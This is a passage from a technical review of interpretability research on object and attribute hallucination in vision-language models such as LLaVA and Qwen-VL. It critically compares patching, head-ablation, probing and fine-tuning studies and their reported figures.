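Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used patching to follow an object from the picture to the answer. Their method, FCCT, asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects that were present in 500 COCO images, and added noise to the images for the corrupted runs. They measured how much of the lost probability of "yes" each patch recovered:

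$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and a patch brings it back to 0.6, the recovery rate is 0.5.

Each patch covered one kind of output in one layer, for one of seven groups of tokens. The groups included the image tokens on the object, the image tokens before and after it, the object's name in the question, and the last token before the answer. The attention modules mattered most at the last token in the middle layers, where this token gathers information from the image and the question. Its attention to the object and to the object's name rises sharply around layer 15. The feed-forward modules mattered at the object's image tokens in early layers, at its name in the question in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers.

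Every object in this experiment was present, so the results show how a model produces a correct "yes". It may well produce a false "yes" the same way. If a model mistakes a papaya for an apple because they look alike, the middle layers would pass on that identification as they would a correct one.

To reduce hallucination, Li, Ye and colleagues take the outputs at the last token from the three middle layers with the highest recovery rates, weight them by those rates, and add them to the outputs of later layers. They do this separately for attention and feed-forward modules. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, while its recall rose from 77.3% to 78.2%. For the newer Qwen2-VL, CHAIR_S fell from 24.8% to 14.2%.

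On the adversarial split of POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 78.96% to 85.17%. Accuracy was 78.46% when Li and colleagues applied the method only to the first ten layers and 80.42% when they applied it only to the last ten, so the choice of layers matters. The exact recovery rates matter less, since accuracy was still 84.42% without them. The baseline is again the score that Leng and colleagues obtained with random sampling, so some of the improvement may come from reduced randomness in the answers.

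### Heads that favor hallucinated words

Tracing real objects does not identify the parts of a model that promote false ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for those parts in LLaVA-1.5 (7B), using captions it wrote for 1,500 COCO images. They kept each caption fixed, set the output of one part to zero, and measured how much the probability of each hallucinated word fell. Keeping the caption fixed avoids a problem with EAZY's test, in which a word could disappear because the model wrote a different caption.

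Silencing attention modules lowered the probability of hallucinated words about 3.5 times as much as silencing feed-forward modules. But removing an attention head may make a hallucinated "microwave" less likely only because the head raises the probability of object words in general, including correct ones such as "stove". To find heads more specific to hallucination, Yang and colleagues subtracted the effect on real object words from the effect on hallucinated ones. They call the highest-scoring heads "hallucination heads", and most of the top 20 are in the middle and late layers.

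The hallucination heads give 4.75 times as much attention to the instruction and the caption so far as to the image, compared with 1.35 times for the heads at the other end of the ranking. Their attention within the text also resembles that of Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA was built, with a similarity of 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top head at the other end. When the researchers repeated LLaVA's training on images, attention changed more slowly in the top three hallucination heads than in the comparison heads. This fits the idea that some heads still rely on text as they did before the model received images.

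However, not every head that favors text is a hallucination head. Yang and colleagues point to head 4 in layer 31, which also favors text but has no effect on hallucination and may just help the model write fluently.

The paper tests two remedies. During generation, the first checks whether any of the 20 hallucination heads puts more than 40% of its attention on text, and if so, sets that head's attention weights on text to zero. The second fine-tunes 30 hallucination heads and the final output layer for 200 steps, with a penalty on attention to text. The table shows the results and the controls for LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

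| Change | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 13.3 |
| Text attention removed in 20 hallucination heads | 29.6 | 8.0 |
| The same for heads ranked without the comparison to real words | 41.8 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuning 30 hallucination heads | 35.0 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning 30 random heads | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 56.3 | 15.6 |

Fine-tuning the same number of random heads did not help, and neither did fine-tuning the whole model, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. The first remedy also lowered CHAIR_S from 43.2% to 35.6% on a collection with objects outside COCO's classes. On COCO, scores that compare the captions' wording with reference captions hardly changed, though these scores only indirectly measure whether the captions left out real objects.

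As with AIR, it is less certain that the heads cause errors *because* they attend to text, since zeroing most of a head's attention nearly silences it. Raising the same heads' attention to the image had no effect, which suggests that their main problem is not too little attention to the image.

### Two groups of modules in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues extended the search to other models and to question answering. They tested Qwen3-VL (8B), LLaVA-1.6 (7B), Llama-3.2-Vision (11B), and two sizes of InternVL3, each on 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward module at a time.

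They grouped the modules into two pathways. The "visual grounding pathway" contains modules whose indirect effect was larger when the model correctly said an object was absent, and the "hallucination pathway" contains modules whose effect was larger when the model hallucinated. A module qualified only if its average effect differed between correct and hallucinated answers by more than 0.3 standard deviations and the difference was statistically significant.

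Each model had between 26 and 48 such modules. The hallucination modules were mostly in early layers or at the two ends of the network, and the grounding modules were mostly in the middle and later layers. The word "pathway" slightly overstates the result, because the method sorts modules into two lists without testing which module passes information to which.

The lists also look different from what Yang and colleagues found in captions. Among the three strongest hallucination modules in each of the five models, eight of the 15 are feed-forward. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and interventions, so attention modules may contribute most to hallucination in captions but not in yes/no answers. Restoring a module after noise also measures something different from silencing it in a normal run.

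### Why the grounding modules change sign

On correctly answered questions, restoring a grounding module usually moved the margin toward the correct answer, with average effects from +0.13 to +1.59 across the five models. On hallucinated questions, restoring the same modules usually moved it toward the wrong answer, with averages from −0.07 to −1.08. The average effect changed sign in all five models. The hallucination modules showed no such consistent pattern.

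An invented second kitchen, in which the model wrongly reports a microwave, shows how this can happen. The clean margin for "no" is −1.6. Noise brings it to −0.4, and restoring the attention module of layer 15 brings it to −1.0. The indirect effect is −0.6, compared with +1.2 in the first kitchen. But in both cases, restoring the module reversed half of the change caused by the noise. The module may have done the same thing both times, which was to pass on whichever answer the model had computed from the picture.

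Some of the change in sign is therefore built into the measurement. Liu and colleagues sort the questions by the clean run's answer, and restoring a module that carries this answer will shift the output toward it. The selection of modules also contributes, because a module counts as part of the grounding pathway only if its effect was larger for correct answers. The change still rules out the idea that the grounding modules keep favoring the correct answer during a hallucination while other modules outweigh them.

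Liu and colleagues conclude that a language prior redirects what the grounding modules encode, but their experiment is at least as strong evidence for an effect of the image. Only the image tokens differ between the clean and corrupted runs, so whatever a restored module brings back must depend on the image, perhaps in combination with the question. A stove that suggests a microwave, or a pale patch that looks like one, would produce this result.

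Noise also complicates this interpretation. If the noisy picture makes a model answer "no" to every question, removing some of the noise's influence can move the answer back toward "yes" even if no specific cue is involved. A corrupted run that differs from the clean one only in the suspected cue would distinguish the two explanations.

### Fewer false reports, but more missed objects

To test whether the hallucination modules cause errors, Liu and colleagues multiplied the modules' outputs by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and 0.5 in the other models. In LLaVA-1.6, scaling all 30 modules lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they scaled only the 10 strongest. The results below are percentages. The last column can be calculated from the other two if half the questions are about objects that are present, as in standard POPE.

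| Model | Accuracy | Absent objects reported | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 88.2 → 87.2 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 85 → 78 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 88.5 → 88.5 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 82 → 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision (11B) | 84.8 → 84.6 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 88 → 74 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 88.4 → 86.4 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 92 → 78 |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 88.0 → 87.8 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 92 → 85 |

Scaling reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 points. Accuracy changed little only because all five models reported fewer absent objects but missed more present ones. Llama-3.2's rate of reporting absent objects fell by 14 percentage points, while its rate of missing present objects rose by about 14. This pattern would be expected if scaling just made the models more inclined to say "no".

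Liu and colleagues tested a version of inference-time intervention, which adds a fixed direction to the outputs of selected heads. They described one setting for InternVL3 (8B) as an over-correction toward "no" because it lowered recall from 92% to 73%, but their own scaling also lowers the model's recall, to about 78%.

The controls show that the choice of modules matters. In the three models tested, scaling the same number of random modules raised the rate of false reports by 0.7 to 7.2 points. Completely removing the grounding modules reduced accuracy to about 50% in every model, but this is weaker evidence that they have a specific role, because removing any 11 to 29 modules could disable a model. In Qwen3-VL, the strongest grounding module is the feed-forward module of the first layer, which all later layers depend on.

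Some of the error counts are also small. If half of LLaVA-1.6's 400 test questions were about absent objects, its 40% reduction is a drop from 10 errors to 6. The accuracies for Llama-3.2 and InternVL3 (8B) are possible with 500 questions but not with 400, so these tests may have included the 100 questions used to choose the settings.

### Thirty-two heads and shorter captions

A model can also avoid false objects in captions by writing less, which Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) measured directly in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5 by how much less each head attends to the image around hallucinated words than around real ones. Because this ranking alone could reflect the words' position in the caption, they then removed candidate heads one at a time, including some that the ranking had not shortlisted, and selected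 the 32 whose removal most affected the log-probability of hallucinated words.

They then fine-tuned only these heads with a small adapter, which adds weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training example paired a human-written COCO caption, as the preferred answer, with one of the model's own hallucinated captions. A second step acts while the model is generating text. If the average share $g$ of attention that the 32 heads give to the image is below 8%, this step lowers the logit of every object word by $10(0.08 - g)$, whether or not the object is in the image. With $g = 0.03$, each object word's logit falls by 0.5, which lowers its odds relative to non-object words by 39%.

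On 400 new COCO images, the two steps together lowered CHAIR_S from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR_I from 15.6% to 9.6%. Recall fell from 78% to 70%, and the average caption shrank from 61 to 30 words. These figures suggest that the captions included roughly half as many false objects and about a tenth fewer real ones, so the model became more selective as well as writing less.

Much of the improvement seems to come from shorter captions. With a limit of 128 new tokens, CHAIR_S was 51.3% for the original model and 21.5% for the changed one, but the original model's captions were almost twice as long. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model's captions averaged 50 words, close to the changed model's 44 at the 128-token limit, and its CHAIR_S was 28.0%. The difference at similar lengths is therefore about 6.5 points instead of 30. This comparison is rough because the shorter limit cuts off the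 original model's captions, while the changed model may have finished its own.

To test whether any 32 heads would have worked as well, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter in the same way on random heads, with the same number in each layer. On 200 images, CHAIR_S was 40.0% with the random heads, no better than the original model, and 10.0% with the selected ones. The choice of heads clearly affected the captions. But the preferred training captions were short, and the comparison does not include the length of the random-head adapter's captions, so the selected heads may partly be the ones through which the model most easily learns to stop early. The selected-head adapter's score also varied a lot between image sets, from 10.0% on these 200 images to 26.5% on the main 400.

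The way the heads were chosen may also have lowered recall. The removal test measured only the effect on hallucinated words. Yang and colleagues had found that ranking heads this way works much less well than subtracting the effect on real words, probably because this ranking also selects heads that support object words in general. Subtracting that effect might preserve more of the real objects.

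### When parts back each other up

Testing parts one at a time can miss a cause that several of them share. Suppose two heads both carry the stove's influence and either one is enough to produce "microwave". Removing just one changes nothing because the other remains, so a researcher would conclude that neither matters. Restoring one head at a time would instead give each full credit for an effect that they produce together.

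Liu and colleagues tested for this by restoring all the modules of a pathway at once. They divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the individual effects:

$$\frac{|\text{IE}(\text{all modules together})|}{\sum_i |\text{IE}(\text{module } i)|}$$

If two modules each restore 1.0 of the margin alone but only 1.2 together, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 across the five models, both pathways and both kinds of answers, and averaged 0.32. The paper interprets this as strong redundancy.

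The ratio can also be low without redundancy, because effects with opposite signs cancel. If three independent modules have effects of +1, +1 and −1, their joint effect is 1 and their sizes sum to 3, so the ratio is 0.33. Mixed signs were common. In LLaVA-1.6, the hallucination modules' effects were positive 43% of the time on correct answers and 63% on hallucinated ones, and these modules had some of the lowest ratios. The evidence for redundancy is better for the grounding modules of Qwen3-VL, where 83% of the effects on correct answers were positive and the ratio was still only 0.37. It would have been 0.66 if all the effects were the same size and simply added up.

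Modules that work in sequence also produce a low ratio. The clean output of a module in layer 20 includes what the module in layer 10 contributed, so restoring both has little more effect than restoring the later one alone, even though neither duplicates the other.

A module's individual effect is therefore a poor guide to how well a remedy that changes several modules will work. Scaling the three or five strongest hallucination modules in LLaVA-1.6 raised the rate of false reports from 5.0% to 6.5%, while scaling eight or ten lowered it to 3.0%. These differences amount to a handful of questions, so chance may explain some of them. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which studies conflicts between an image and the model's knowledge, gets around redundancy another way, by restoring a layer's output at every position at once.

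### Replacing noise with a meaningful edit

Noise makes a crude comparison because it damages the stove, the tiles, the worktop and everything else at once, so a module that recovers the answer may carry information about any of them. Grant and colleagues' warning about unnatural internal vectors also applies here, since patching inserts a clean value into a state that heavy noise has already made unusual.

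In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) replace the noise with an edit that changes one meaningful feature of the picture. For the question "Is the sofa red?", they outline the sofa and use an image editor to repaint it in another color. They also change objects and relations, for example by making a person who was riding a horse feed it instead. They check the edits by hand and discard about 10% of them. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly for the original picture and differently after the edit.

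To check how much else changed, they compared the vision encoder's overall description of each picture before and after. For questions about color, the similarity was 0.92 with the edit, 0.60 with a mask and 0.50 with fairly strong noise. It was 0.88 with light noise, but noise that weak may not change the answer. For questions about actions, the similarity was 0.85 with the edit and 0.42 with a mask.

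Patching with these edits as the corrupted runs gave results consistent with FCCT's. At the last token of LLaVA-1.5, the most influential attention module was in layer 16 and the most influential feed-forward module was in layer 18. The models also linked objects in the picture to the question in earlier layers than they linked colors or relations. The rough route therefore does not seem to result from the noise.

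The same approach could test a spurious feature. The clean run would use a picture of a kitchen with no microwave, where the stove leads the model to say there is one. The corrupted run would use the same picture with a plain cabinet in place of the stove. If a module restored the false "yes" in the corrupted run, it would have to carry information about the stove. *V-SEAM* edits what the question asks about, not a co-occurring object that misleads the model, so it demonstrates the technique but does not test spurious features.

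Researchers can also keep the image the same and change the question. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* compares a neutral question with one that wrongly assumes an absent object is present. Restoring a head's output from the neutral run during the misleading run shows whether that head had pushed the model toward the false assumption or away from it. In all five models, the effect promoting the error was spread across more heads than the effect resisting it. The five strongest resisting heads made up 27.2% of the total resisting effect, while the five strongest promoting heads made up 14.0% of the total promoting effect.

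Silencing the promoting heads lowered the error rate in all five models, for example from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT. Silencing the resisting heads raised the error rate, and silencing random heads changed it little. Because the picture was identical in both runs, these results show how a misleading question affects the model, not how a misleading visual feature such as a stove does.

The choice of replacement does not always matter much. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) labeled heads using Gaussian noise, uniform noise, zeros, and tokens taken from another image or text. The share of heads with each label changed moderately, but the main finding about hallucinated words held with each replacement. Yang and colleagues found almost the same ranking of heads (rank correlation 0.96) when they replaced a head's output with its average instead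 of zero.

### Heads chosen on one benchmark

Which heads are identified as hallucination heads may depend as much on the test as on the model. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ranked LLaVA-1.5's heads by how much they favor wrong answers over right ones. The ranking from POPE's adversarial split correlated at 0.82 with the one from the random split and at 0.84 with one from a different image collection. When they asked similar questions about the same pictures in multiple-choice form, the correlation was only 0.12.

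One reason may be that the model uses the picture differently in each format. When Qian and colleagues blocked the answer's attention to the image, accuracy on the adversarial split dropped only from 80.9% to 79.7%, since the question tokens had already gathered what the model needed. In captioning, the same block raised CHAIR_I from 14.6% to 32.4%. Heads that bring visual information to the output may therefore look unimportant in a yes/no test but be essential for captions. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the link between a head's image attention and hallucination also reverses between POPE and COCO captions.

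Improving a model's accuracy on one kind of question may not reduce its hallucinations. Besides patching, Wang and colleagues searched for attention heads that help or harm LLaVA-1.5's answers to yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. Removing the ten most harmful heads raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. They then strengthened the helpful heads, weakened the harmful ones and tested the model on POPE. Accuracy on the adversarial split rose from 83.5% to 84.3% because the model missed fewer of the objects that were present. But the published figures imply that it also wrongly reported slightly more of the absent objects, about 10.9% instead of 9.7%.

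Liu and colleagues tested transfer more directly by applying their POPE settings unchanged to AMBER's yes/no questions. False answers about relations between objects fell by 36–47% in Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2 and InternVL3 (8B), but by only 6% in LLaVA-1.6 and not at all in InternVL3 (14B). False answers about attributes, such as color, fell by 23% in Llama-3.2 and 17% in InternVL3 (8B) and barely changed in the other three. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors about relations, like errors about objects, come mainly from relying on what usually appears together, while errors about attributes come from imprecise vision.

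This uneven transfer is also evidence against a general shift toward "no" in Qwen3-VL. The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so such a shift should have improved the model's answers about attributes too, but they did not improve. A modest shift is still possible if the model was too sure of those wrong answers for the shift to reverse them.

Heads that respond to a false assumption in the question can affect more than one kind of error. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance*, silencing heads identified using questions about absent objects cut LLaVA-NeXT's errors about attributes from 65.4% to 33.0%, a larger drop than for errors about objects. Such heads may make the model go along with the user's wording, whatever it is about. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that they originate in the language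 model, because two VLMs built on the same language model share many of the heads that copy a wrong number from the prompt.

When models are less closely related, researchers have to repeat the search. Liu and colleagues compared the effects layer by layer and found little similarity between models, even between the two sizes of InternVL3. The benefit can also be smaller in models that hallucinate less to begin with. With heads selected separately for each model, Yang and colleagues' decoding method lowered CHAIR_S by 22.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 (7B), 9.8 points in LLaVA-1.5 (13B) and 2.8 points in LLaVA-1.6 (34B), where only 10 heads stood out instead of 42.

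## Whether the error starts in the image encoding or in its use

Restoring a module's output can show which parts of a model pass on an answer, but not whether those parts received an accurate picture. When a model reports a microwave in a kitchen that has none, there are three accounts of where the error starts:

- The encoding lacks the evidence or distorts it. For example, the image tokens for the pale patch on the worktop may resemble those of a real microwave.
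- The image tokens describe the worktop correctly, but later layers don't use that information.
- The word never depended on the image, and the model would have written "microwave" after "a kitchen with a stove and a" whatever the picture showed.

If the first account is right, the remedy is a better encoder or projector. For the second it is better access to what the model has already encoded, and for the third a weaker language prior. Che and colleagues estimate that 80% of hallucinated objects come from the image, and Wang, Yang and colleagues found a two-to-one split by masking. Neither result can be used to choose between the first two accounts, because an object can depend on the image even when the encoding is correct, as when the model infers a microwave from a correctly encoded stove.

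### Searching the image tokens for the right answer

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" If a model answers "green" when the light is red, its image tokens may still encode that the light is red. In both models tested, LLaVA-1.6 (7B) and Qwen2.5-VL (7B), the image tokens come before the question, so they cannot contain anything taken from it.

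Their probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to every image token inside a box that annotators drew around the object. Each token's score is the share of other color words that rank below "red", so it is 0.9 if "red" outranks nine of ten. VELens averages the scores over the box in each layer, and a small classifier predicts from all the layers' averages whether "red" is present. A second classifier checks for the traffic light itself. VELens counts the evidence as encoded only if both classifiers give a positive result.

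In tests against human annotations, the best combination of classifiers reached an AUROC of 95% for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. The probe detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Because a probe can be mistaken, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let $u$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and $u_{\text{noise}}$ the same share after they add noise to the object. They assume that when the evidence is truly missing, the probe reports none at least as often as it does for the noisy pictures. The share of errors with encoded evidence is then at least

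$$1 - \frac{u}{u_{\text{noise}}}$$

For LLaVA, $u$ is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that $u_{\text{noise}}$ is about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The assumption can fail when the object's identity is enough to predict the attribute. A probe that detects a stop sign could output "red" even if the model had not encoded the sign's color. Noise hides the sign as well as its color, so the probe would indicate missing evidence more often for the noisy picture than for a clear one that lacks only the color. The bound would then be too high.

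The probe also tests each color separately, so an error counts as "encoded but unused" even if the image tokens also support the model's wrong answer. Some of these errors may come from coarse labels. Veikherman and colleagues grouped the original annotations into a few options, which relabeled "beige" as "white" and "octagonal" as "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong, although "triangular" is hardly more accurate.

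### Raising attention to the right object

If the evidence is present but unused, directing the model to it should help. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the attention scores from all question tokens to the image tokens inside the object's box, in every head and layer. In a head that gave the object 2% of its attention, this would raise the share to about 13%.

The change corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports the diagnosis, since the probe predicted which errors were easier to correct. But about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so either the main problem was something other than too little attention, or the probe had found information that the model cannot use. Raising attention to another region of the same size would show how many answers change for reasons unrelated to the object.

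The boost of 2 also made 4.74% of previously correct answers wrong. That share was 3.26% with a boost of 1 and 9.99% with a boost of 3, and Veikherman and colleagues chose 2 to keep it below 5%. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong before the boost. If the same rates held for LLaVA alone, the boost would correct about nine answers in every 100 and make about three correct ones wrong. The method is not yet a practical remedy because it needs a box around the right object.

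*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap between encoding and use by blurring the region that a question asks about. On 83 pictures where the blur hardly changed Qwen3-VL's output, simple classifiers given only the vision encoder's output could tell blurred from clear pictures 72–79% of the time across six models. The models' most likely answer changed in only 2–11% of these cases.

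This is weaker evidence than a probe for the answer, because an encoder can register a blur without encoding the color of a traffic light. The choice of pictures also guaranteed a low rate of change for Qwen3-VL, though not for the other five models. An insensitive answer is also not necessarily wrong. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual details, it did worse on the most sensitive fifth, getting 25.0% wrong compared with 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth.

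### The blue banana

Pictures that contradict general knowledge provide a cleaner test, because researchers know both competing answers in advance. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* used 493 photographs of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. Some models almost always gave the color in the picture, while others often gave the object's usual color.

The researchers compared each model's internal vectors for the blue banana with those for a normal yellow one. If weak encoding caused the error, the two sets of vectors would be more alike when the model wrongly answered "yellow". Across ten models, the average difference between them for correct answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for wrong ones. Classifiers could also identify the color from early layers about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not.

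They then tested causation with activation patching. They took the internal vectors from the run with the yellow banana and inserted them into the run with the blue one, at every token position in a single layer. This changed 60–84% of the answers from the visible color to the usual one. Patching only the image tokens changed 51–84%, and patching only the text tokens changed 0–2%.

This shows that the image tokens determine the answer, but it doesn't show that a language prior overrides them when the model is wrong. The inserted vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana, whose visible color is also its usual color, so a model that simply reported the color in its image tokens would switch from "blue" to "yellow" too. The design also explains why no answer changed in the opposite direction. The evidence about wrong answers therefore comes from the comparison of encodings, which involves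 no intervention.

One of the paper's two remedies adds the average difference between altered and normal pictures to the model's vectors in an early layer. This raised InternVL2's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0%, correcting 16 of 293 answers but making six correct ones wrong. The other adjusts only 100 learned features of those vectors and raised accuracy to 87.4%, correcting 14 answers but making three correct ones wrong. All 293 pictures showed unusual colors, so the experiment did not test whether either remedy would make the model call a normal banana blue.

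### When the question asks for knowledge

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied the opposite error with similar pictures. They showed five models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked either what color it was in the picture or what color strawberries usually are. The models did well on the first question. On the second, their accuracy was 92–96% with normal pictures but 18–56% with altered ones, because they often reported the color in the picture.

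Lietzow and colleagues took pictures for which a model had correctly answered questions about both the object's usual color and its visible color, and looked for attention heads that carry the difference between the two answers. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads stood out, including a few that worked against the expected answer. Silencing the heads that promoted the expected answer changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual color to the visible color, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the visible color. They conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

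The comparison makes this result somewhat more likely. The two runs use the same picture but different questions, so some of these heads may carry the instruction in "usually" rather than the remembered color. Without that instruction, the model would naturally report the visible color. When Lietzow and colleagues instead kept the question fixed and changed the picture, silencing the heads they found altered 1.8–40.6% of answers about the visible color. Those answers therefore also depend on particular heads, though less than answers about the remembered color do.

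The two studies also got different results from patching only the last token before the answer, which had almost no effect in *Arbitration Failure* but strong effects in Lietzow and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the runs differed in the picture in *Arbitration Failure* and in the question in the other study. Later layers can still read "blue" from the unpatched image tokens when the picture differs, whereas the last token's vector already carries much of what distinguishes the runs when the question differs.

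Neither result shows why a model sometimes calls a blue banana yellow when asked what it sees. Lietzow and colleagues analyzed only cases in which the model could answer both questions, so they did not test whether the memory heads cause that error. Silencing these heads in the failed cases from *Arbitration Failure* would test this directly.

### When the image makes the wrong answer more likely

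In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) challenge the idea that attribute errors come from a language prior. They asked three models yes/no questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" about 3,597 attributes that the objects did not have. For each question, they measured the margin between "yes" and "no" with the real picture and again with a plain gray one.

The margin with the real picture correlated with the errors at 0.76 to 0.84, which is expected because a positive margin with the real picture is a wrong "yes". The margin with the gray picture correlated with the errors at only 0.07 to 0.18. A classifier that used only the gray-picture margin was right 58.5–59.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The bias in the question alone therefore predicts very little about which pictures lead to errors.

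For colors, subtracting part of the gray-picture margin lowered the rate of wrong "yes" answers from 33.8% to 22.2% in Qwen2.5-VL (3B), but it also made the model miss more colors that were present. F1 fell from 73.7% to 71.4%. For materials, the same correction made no difference in two of the three models.

Subtracting the prior failed because the picture, rather than the question, had moved the model toward "yes". For the materials that caused the most trouble, the gray-picture margin was zero or negative. Suppose the real picture gives "leather" a margin of +1.2 and the gray picture gives −0.8. Subtracting the prior gives 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0, which makes the wrong answer more likely.

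Some of the answers counted as errors were not real errors. Qwen answered "yes" to 45.5% of the questions about objects that were supposedly not steel, but 18 of the 20 objects it got wrong looked metallic. Not counting those 18 as errors lowers the rate to 4.5%. Metallic-looking objects do not explain the error rates for paper and rubber, which were 41.9% and 44.4%.

### Where training repairs the error

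Zhang, Zhan and Wang then tried to reduce the errors with preference training, which raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one. Training Qwen's language layers this way increased wrong "yes" answers about materials by about two percentage points. They attribute the increase to the frozen vision encoder, which prevented the training from changing how the model encoded materials.

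But another of their tests weakens this explanation. A classifier trained on the model's vectors at layer 28 of 36 lowered the rate of wrong "yes" answers by 10.8 points but raised the rate of wrong "no" answers by 5.6. The language layers had therefore received some useful information about the material and lost it later. Training those layers better might recover it, so one failed attempt does not show that the encoder must change.

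Training a separate small adapter in the vision encoder for each of six materials did work, lowering Qwen's average rate of wrong "yes" answers for these words from 38.1% to 23.9%. Leaving out steel, whose labels are doubtful, gives a similar drop, from 36.6% to 24.1%. A single adapter trained for all the words lowered the rate only to 31.1% and worsened the results for leather. In another attempt, a shared adapter led the model to answer "no" to everything.

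Fixing an error in the encoder does not prove that the error began there. If the last layers weaken the signal for paper, a stronger signal from the encoder can compensate. Zhang and colleagues found that their adapters improved the signal mainly in layers 28 to 36, which fits this possibility. They leave open whether the problem comes from how the late layers use the information or from too few examples of materials in the original training.

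### Words that the image hardly changes

The third account, that the word never depended on the image, is easiest to test on captions. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* keeps the words of a caption fixed and compares each word's probability $p$ with its probability $p_{\text{noise}}$ when heavy noise covers the picture:

$$d = \frac{p - p_{\text{noise}}}{\max(p,\ p_{\text{noise}})}$$

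If noise lowers a word's probability from 0.60 to 0.30, $d$ is 0.5. The paper calls words with $d$ of at least 0.25 image-positive, those below −0.25 image-negative, and those in between image-invariant.

In LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images, most hallucinated objects and most real objects were image-invariant, so invariance does not distinguish the two. The image may still have influenced an invariant object, because the measure captures only the image's direct effect, not its effect through earlier words such as "kitchen".

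Zhao and colleagues' finding that hallucinated words depend on the image seems to conflict with the third account, but both studies are consistent with a small direct effect on most words. Zhao and colleagues measured average increases in log-probability of 0.185 for hallucinated words and 0.211 for others. In a single word, these increases would correspond to a $d$ of 0.17 and 0.19, both in the invariant range.

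The training remedy gives image-negative words more weight during the second half of fine-tuning. Each word's loss is weighted by $e^{0.5w}$, where $w$ is $-d$ if $d$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so the most image-negative word possible counts 1.65 times as much as an image-positive one. Most image-negative words don't name objects, so this weighting shifts the training away from naming objects.

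Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 (7B) with this weighting on 150,000 instruction examples lowered CHAIR_S from 57.0% to 48.8%. Recall fell only from 78.7% to 77.6%, and captions became about 5% shorter. But the opposite weighting, which emphasizes image-positive words, also lowered CHAIR_S, to 52.2%. On a smaller training set, only the first weighting helped.

The same paper also removed whole training examples according to their total $d$. Its controls show how much of an improvement can come from changing the training set at all:

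| Examples removed | CHAIR_S | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 78.7% |
| Random 10% | 52.8% | 78.6% |
| Random 20% | 50.4% | 78.3% |
| Least image-dependent 20% | 46.8% | 78.4% |
| Most image-dependent 10% | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| Most image-dependent 20% | 48.4% | 75.2% |

Removing a random fifth of the examples lowered CHAIR_S by 6.6 points, nearly as much as the 8.2 points from the new weighting. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may matter, and a smaller training set also means fewer training steps. The best selection, which removed the examples that depended most on the image, still did clearly better than random removal. That is hard to explain if hallucination comes mainly from words that don't depend on the image. These examples may describe details too fine for the model to see, which would teach it to guess.

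### When the projector brings companions together

One version of the first account would explain companion objects such as the stove and the microwave. If the model represents objects that often appear together as similar vectors, a picture of one could activate the word for the other. The association would then already be in the image tokens.

In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern by averaging LLaVA's vectors for each kind of object. The averages for a dining table and the ten objects that most often appear with it showed little clustering after the frozen vision encoder, but were close together after the trained projector. They stayed close through the first 15 layers of the language model, spread out by layer 30, and were close again in the last layer.

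The clusters appear only after the trained projector, so the projector probably creates them. They could come from photographs in which the objects appear together, but they could also come from similarity in meaning. The projector learns to produce vectors that a language model can use, and language models represent related words such as "table" and "chair" as similar vectors.

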